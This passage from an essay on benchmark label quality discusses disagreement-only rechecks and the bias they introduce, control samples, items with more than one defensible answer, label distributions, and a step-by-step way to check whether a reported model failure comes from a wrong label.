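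*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how experts and a model correct each other. The team asked specialists with doctoral-level training to check claims in long AI-written research reports from their own fields. The team also hid claims with known answers among them, most of which it had altered to make them false. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. In the test set, the team had altered 120 of the 143 hidden claims, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 84%, and the specialists must have accepted many of the false claims.

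The specialists then saw a model's verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label, and decided whether to change the label. After three rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. In the first round, the model was right and the specialist wrong on 28% of the claims, and the specialist accepted the model's verdict on four-fifths of these. The specialist was right and the model wrong on another 16%, and the specialist rejected the model's verdict on about four-fifths of those.

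On 11% of the hidden claims, though, both were wrong at the start and the label stayed wrong. A recheck limited to disagreements may miss such errors because it skips any label that matches the model's answer.

This also biases any score recalculated after the recheck. Huang and colleagues ran their fact-checking system on two older benchmarks and rechecked only the items where it disagreed with the label. On SciFact, the system's estimated accuracy was 84.6% before the recheck and 94.7% after it. On Factcheck-Bench, it rose by 11 points to 93.0%. Rechecking only disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it. If the system and the label shared a mistake on 5% of the SciFact items where they agreed, its true accuracy would be about 90.5%. The gains also include items that the team considered ambiguous or impossible to verify, so not all of the increase came from wrong labels.

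Cecil and Freedman warn of the same problem in their medical data, where adjudicators saw disputed passages almost exclusively. They advise against treating scores on those labels as unbiased estimates. A recheck also only produces another label, and their adjudicators sometimes disagreed with each other. Two medical professionals who judged the same passage agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

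The remedy is a control sample. The team draws some items at random from those on which the model and the label agree, mixes them with the disputed ones, and doesn't tell the experts which are which. Philippov and colleagues note that an earlier recheck of a language dataset included such a sample. If 100 agreed items contain no errors, the error rate among all agreed items is probably below 3%. If they contain ten, rechecking only the disputed items would miss a large share of the errors.

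### Three possible verdicts

A recheck can find a model error, a label error, both, or more than one defensible answer. Many audits merge label errors with items that have more than one defensible answer. But a wrong label needs correcting, while an item with two good answers needs a clearer question, a second accepted answer or removal.

One of HLE-Verified's corrections concerns speculative decoding, in which a fast "draft" model proposes the next words of a text and a slower model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the proposals should be accepted if the same model fills both roles. The original answer was slightly less than always, because the two roles use different computations on a graphics chip and rounding makes their results differ. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is what the algorithm implies in theory. An engineer who had observed real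 systems could reasonably defend the original answer, so it would have been better to clarify whether the question was about theory or hardware than to replace the answer.

Experts can disagree about an item that has only one good answer, because one of them may have missed something and may realise it when she reads the other's reasons. If they understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the question or the guidelines probably don't settle the answer.

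### Keeping the disagreement

When annotators reasonably disagree, a team can publish the distribution of labels instead of the majority label. Suppose 100 mathematicians judge a proof that 97 is prime, and the proof never tests division by 7. Sixty call the missing test an error and 40 accept the proof. A model that accepts the proof is wrong under the majority label. If the team publishes the distribution, the model can instead estimate the probability that a mathematician would call the missing test an error, and the benchmark scores how far the estimate is from 60%. A model that answers 100% also loses points, because 40 of the mathematicians accepted the proof.

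Philippov and colleagues cite research arguing that this kind of disagreement contains information about language and people, which is lost when the disagreement is settled. Their own data partly support the argument. On the hardest items, Fleiss' kappa among the three professional lexicographers was only 0.537, because the dictionary drew finer distinctions than they could reproduce. When the researchers merged closely related senses, agreement and model accuracy both rose.

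They reply that a benchmark meant to rank systems still needs one defensible label per item. They therefore publish a single label along with each lexicographer's choice and reasons, so that others can use the disagreement. This seems best for most reasoning benchmarks too. If 40 of 100 readers overlook a false step in a proof, the step is still false, and a model shouldn't earn credit for predicting their oversight. A distribution of labels makes sense for the proof about 97 only because both groups can see the gap and disagree about whether it matters.

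Distributions are also expensive because they require many annotators. The standard error of the 60% is about 5 points with 100 annotators and about 28 with three. For many items, it is cheaper to accept every answer that passes review, such as either step 2 or step 3 as the first error. Otherwise the team can drop the item. Land and Bikel point out that such items may still be useful for training, where noise averages out over many examples, but are poorly suited to ranking models.

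### Replacing the labels to test a conclusion

A benchmark can have many doubtful labels and still support its main conclusion. To check whether it does, researchers can replace some of the labels with better ones and recalculate the result.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests decisions under written rules, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, and checks the justification as well as the decision. In one example, a response rejects a claim because the customer missed a deadline, although a valid waiver had removed the deadline. Another response accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss. Both decisions are correct, but only the second has a complete justification. On average across six models, 40.2% of correct decisions lacked a complete justification.

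That figure depends on automatic labels. A language model extracted the claims from each response, and a program compared them with a list of what a complete justification requires. Three senior experts then independently reviewed a balanced sample. Their combined judgement matched the automatic label on 87.08% of responses, with a kappa of 0.739.

Replacing the automatic labels with the experts' labels changed the share of correct decisions with an incomplete justification by less than two percentage points on each of the four tasks. The change can be small even if the experts overturn many labels, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if they overturned 130 of 1,000 labels, 70 from "incomplete" to "complete" and 60 the other way, the rate would change by only one point. The model the team had trained to recognise complete justifications still outperformed both comparison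 models under the experts' labels.

The labels therefore seem to support the conclusion that models often omit part of the justification, but not a claim that one particular response is incomplete, since the experts would have reversed about one label in eight. Even with 87% agreement, the overall rate could be off by about 13 points if nearly all of the errors ran in one direction.

### Checking a reported failure

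Suppose a report says that a leading model failed a reasoning question, and gives the question and the reference label. A reader can work through the case in this order.

1. Read the model's full answer and rule out a scoring fault. The model may have given the stored answer in a different form, such as a fraction instead of a decimal.
2. Find out how the benchmark chose the question. If the builders kept only questions that models failed and nobody solved them independently, a wrong label is a serious possibility from the start.
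3. Estimate the odds with the formula for disagreements, using the benchmark's label error rate and the model's accuracy on similar questions with reliable labels. For a 95%-accurate model and 5% wrong labels, the odds are even.
4. Solve the question, or ask a specialist to, before looking at either answer. People who have read a confident solution find it harder to notice what is wrong with it.
5. Compare the two answers without knowing which is the model's. A calculation, a counterexample or a published result should count for more than the number of people or models on each side.
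6. Decide between a model error, a label error and more than one defensible answer. If the evidence doesn't settle it, leave the case open.
7. Before drawing a conclusion about the model or the benchmark, repeat this for a random sample of failures and some apparent successes, then recalculate the score.

Suppose the label for the proof about 97 marks step 3 as the first error, but the model accepted the whole proof. Suppose also that the scoring is sound and a specialist confirms that the test for 7 is missing. The model was wrong if the guidelines count missing justifications as errors, and the label was wrong if they exclude them. If the guidelines don't mention missing justifications, both answers are defensible, and the reported failure is due to a fault in the guidelines.
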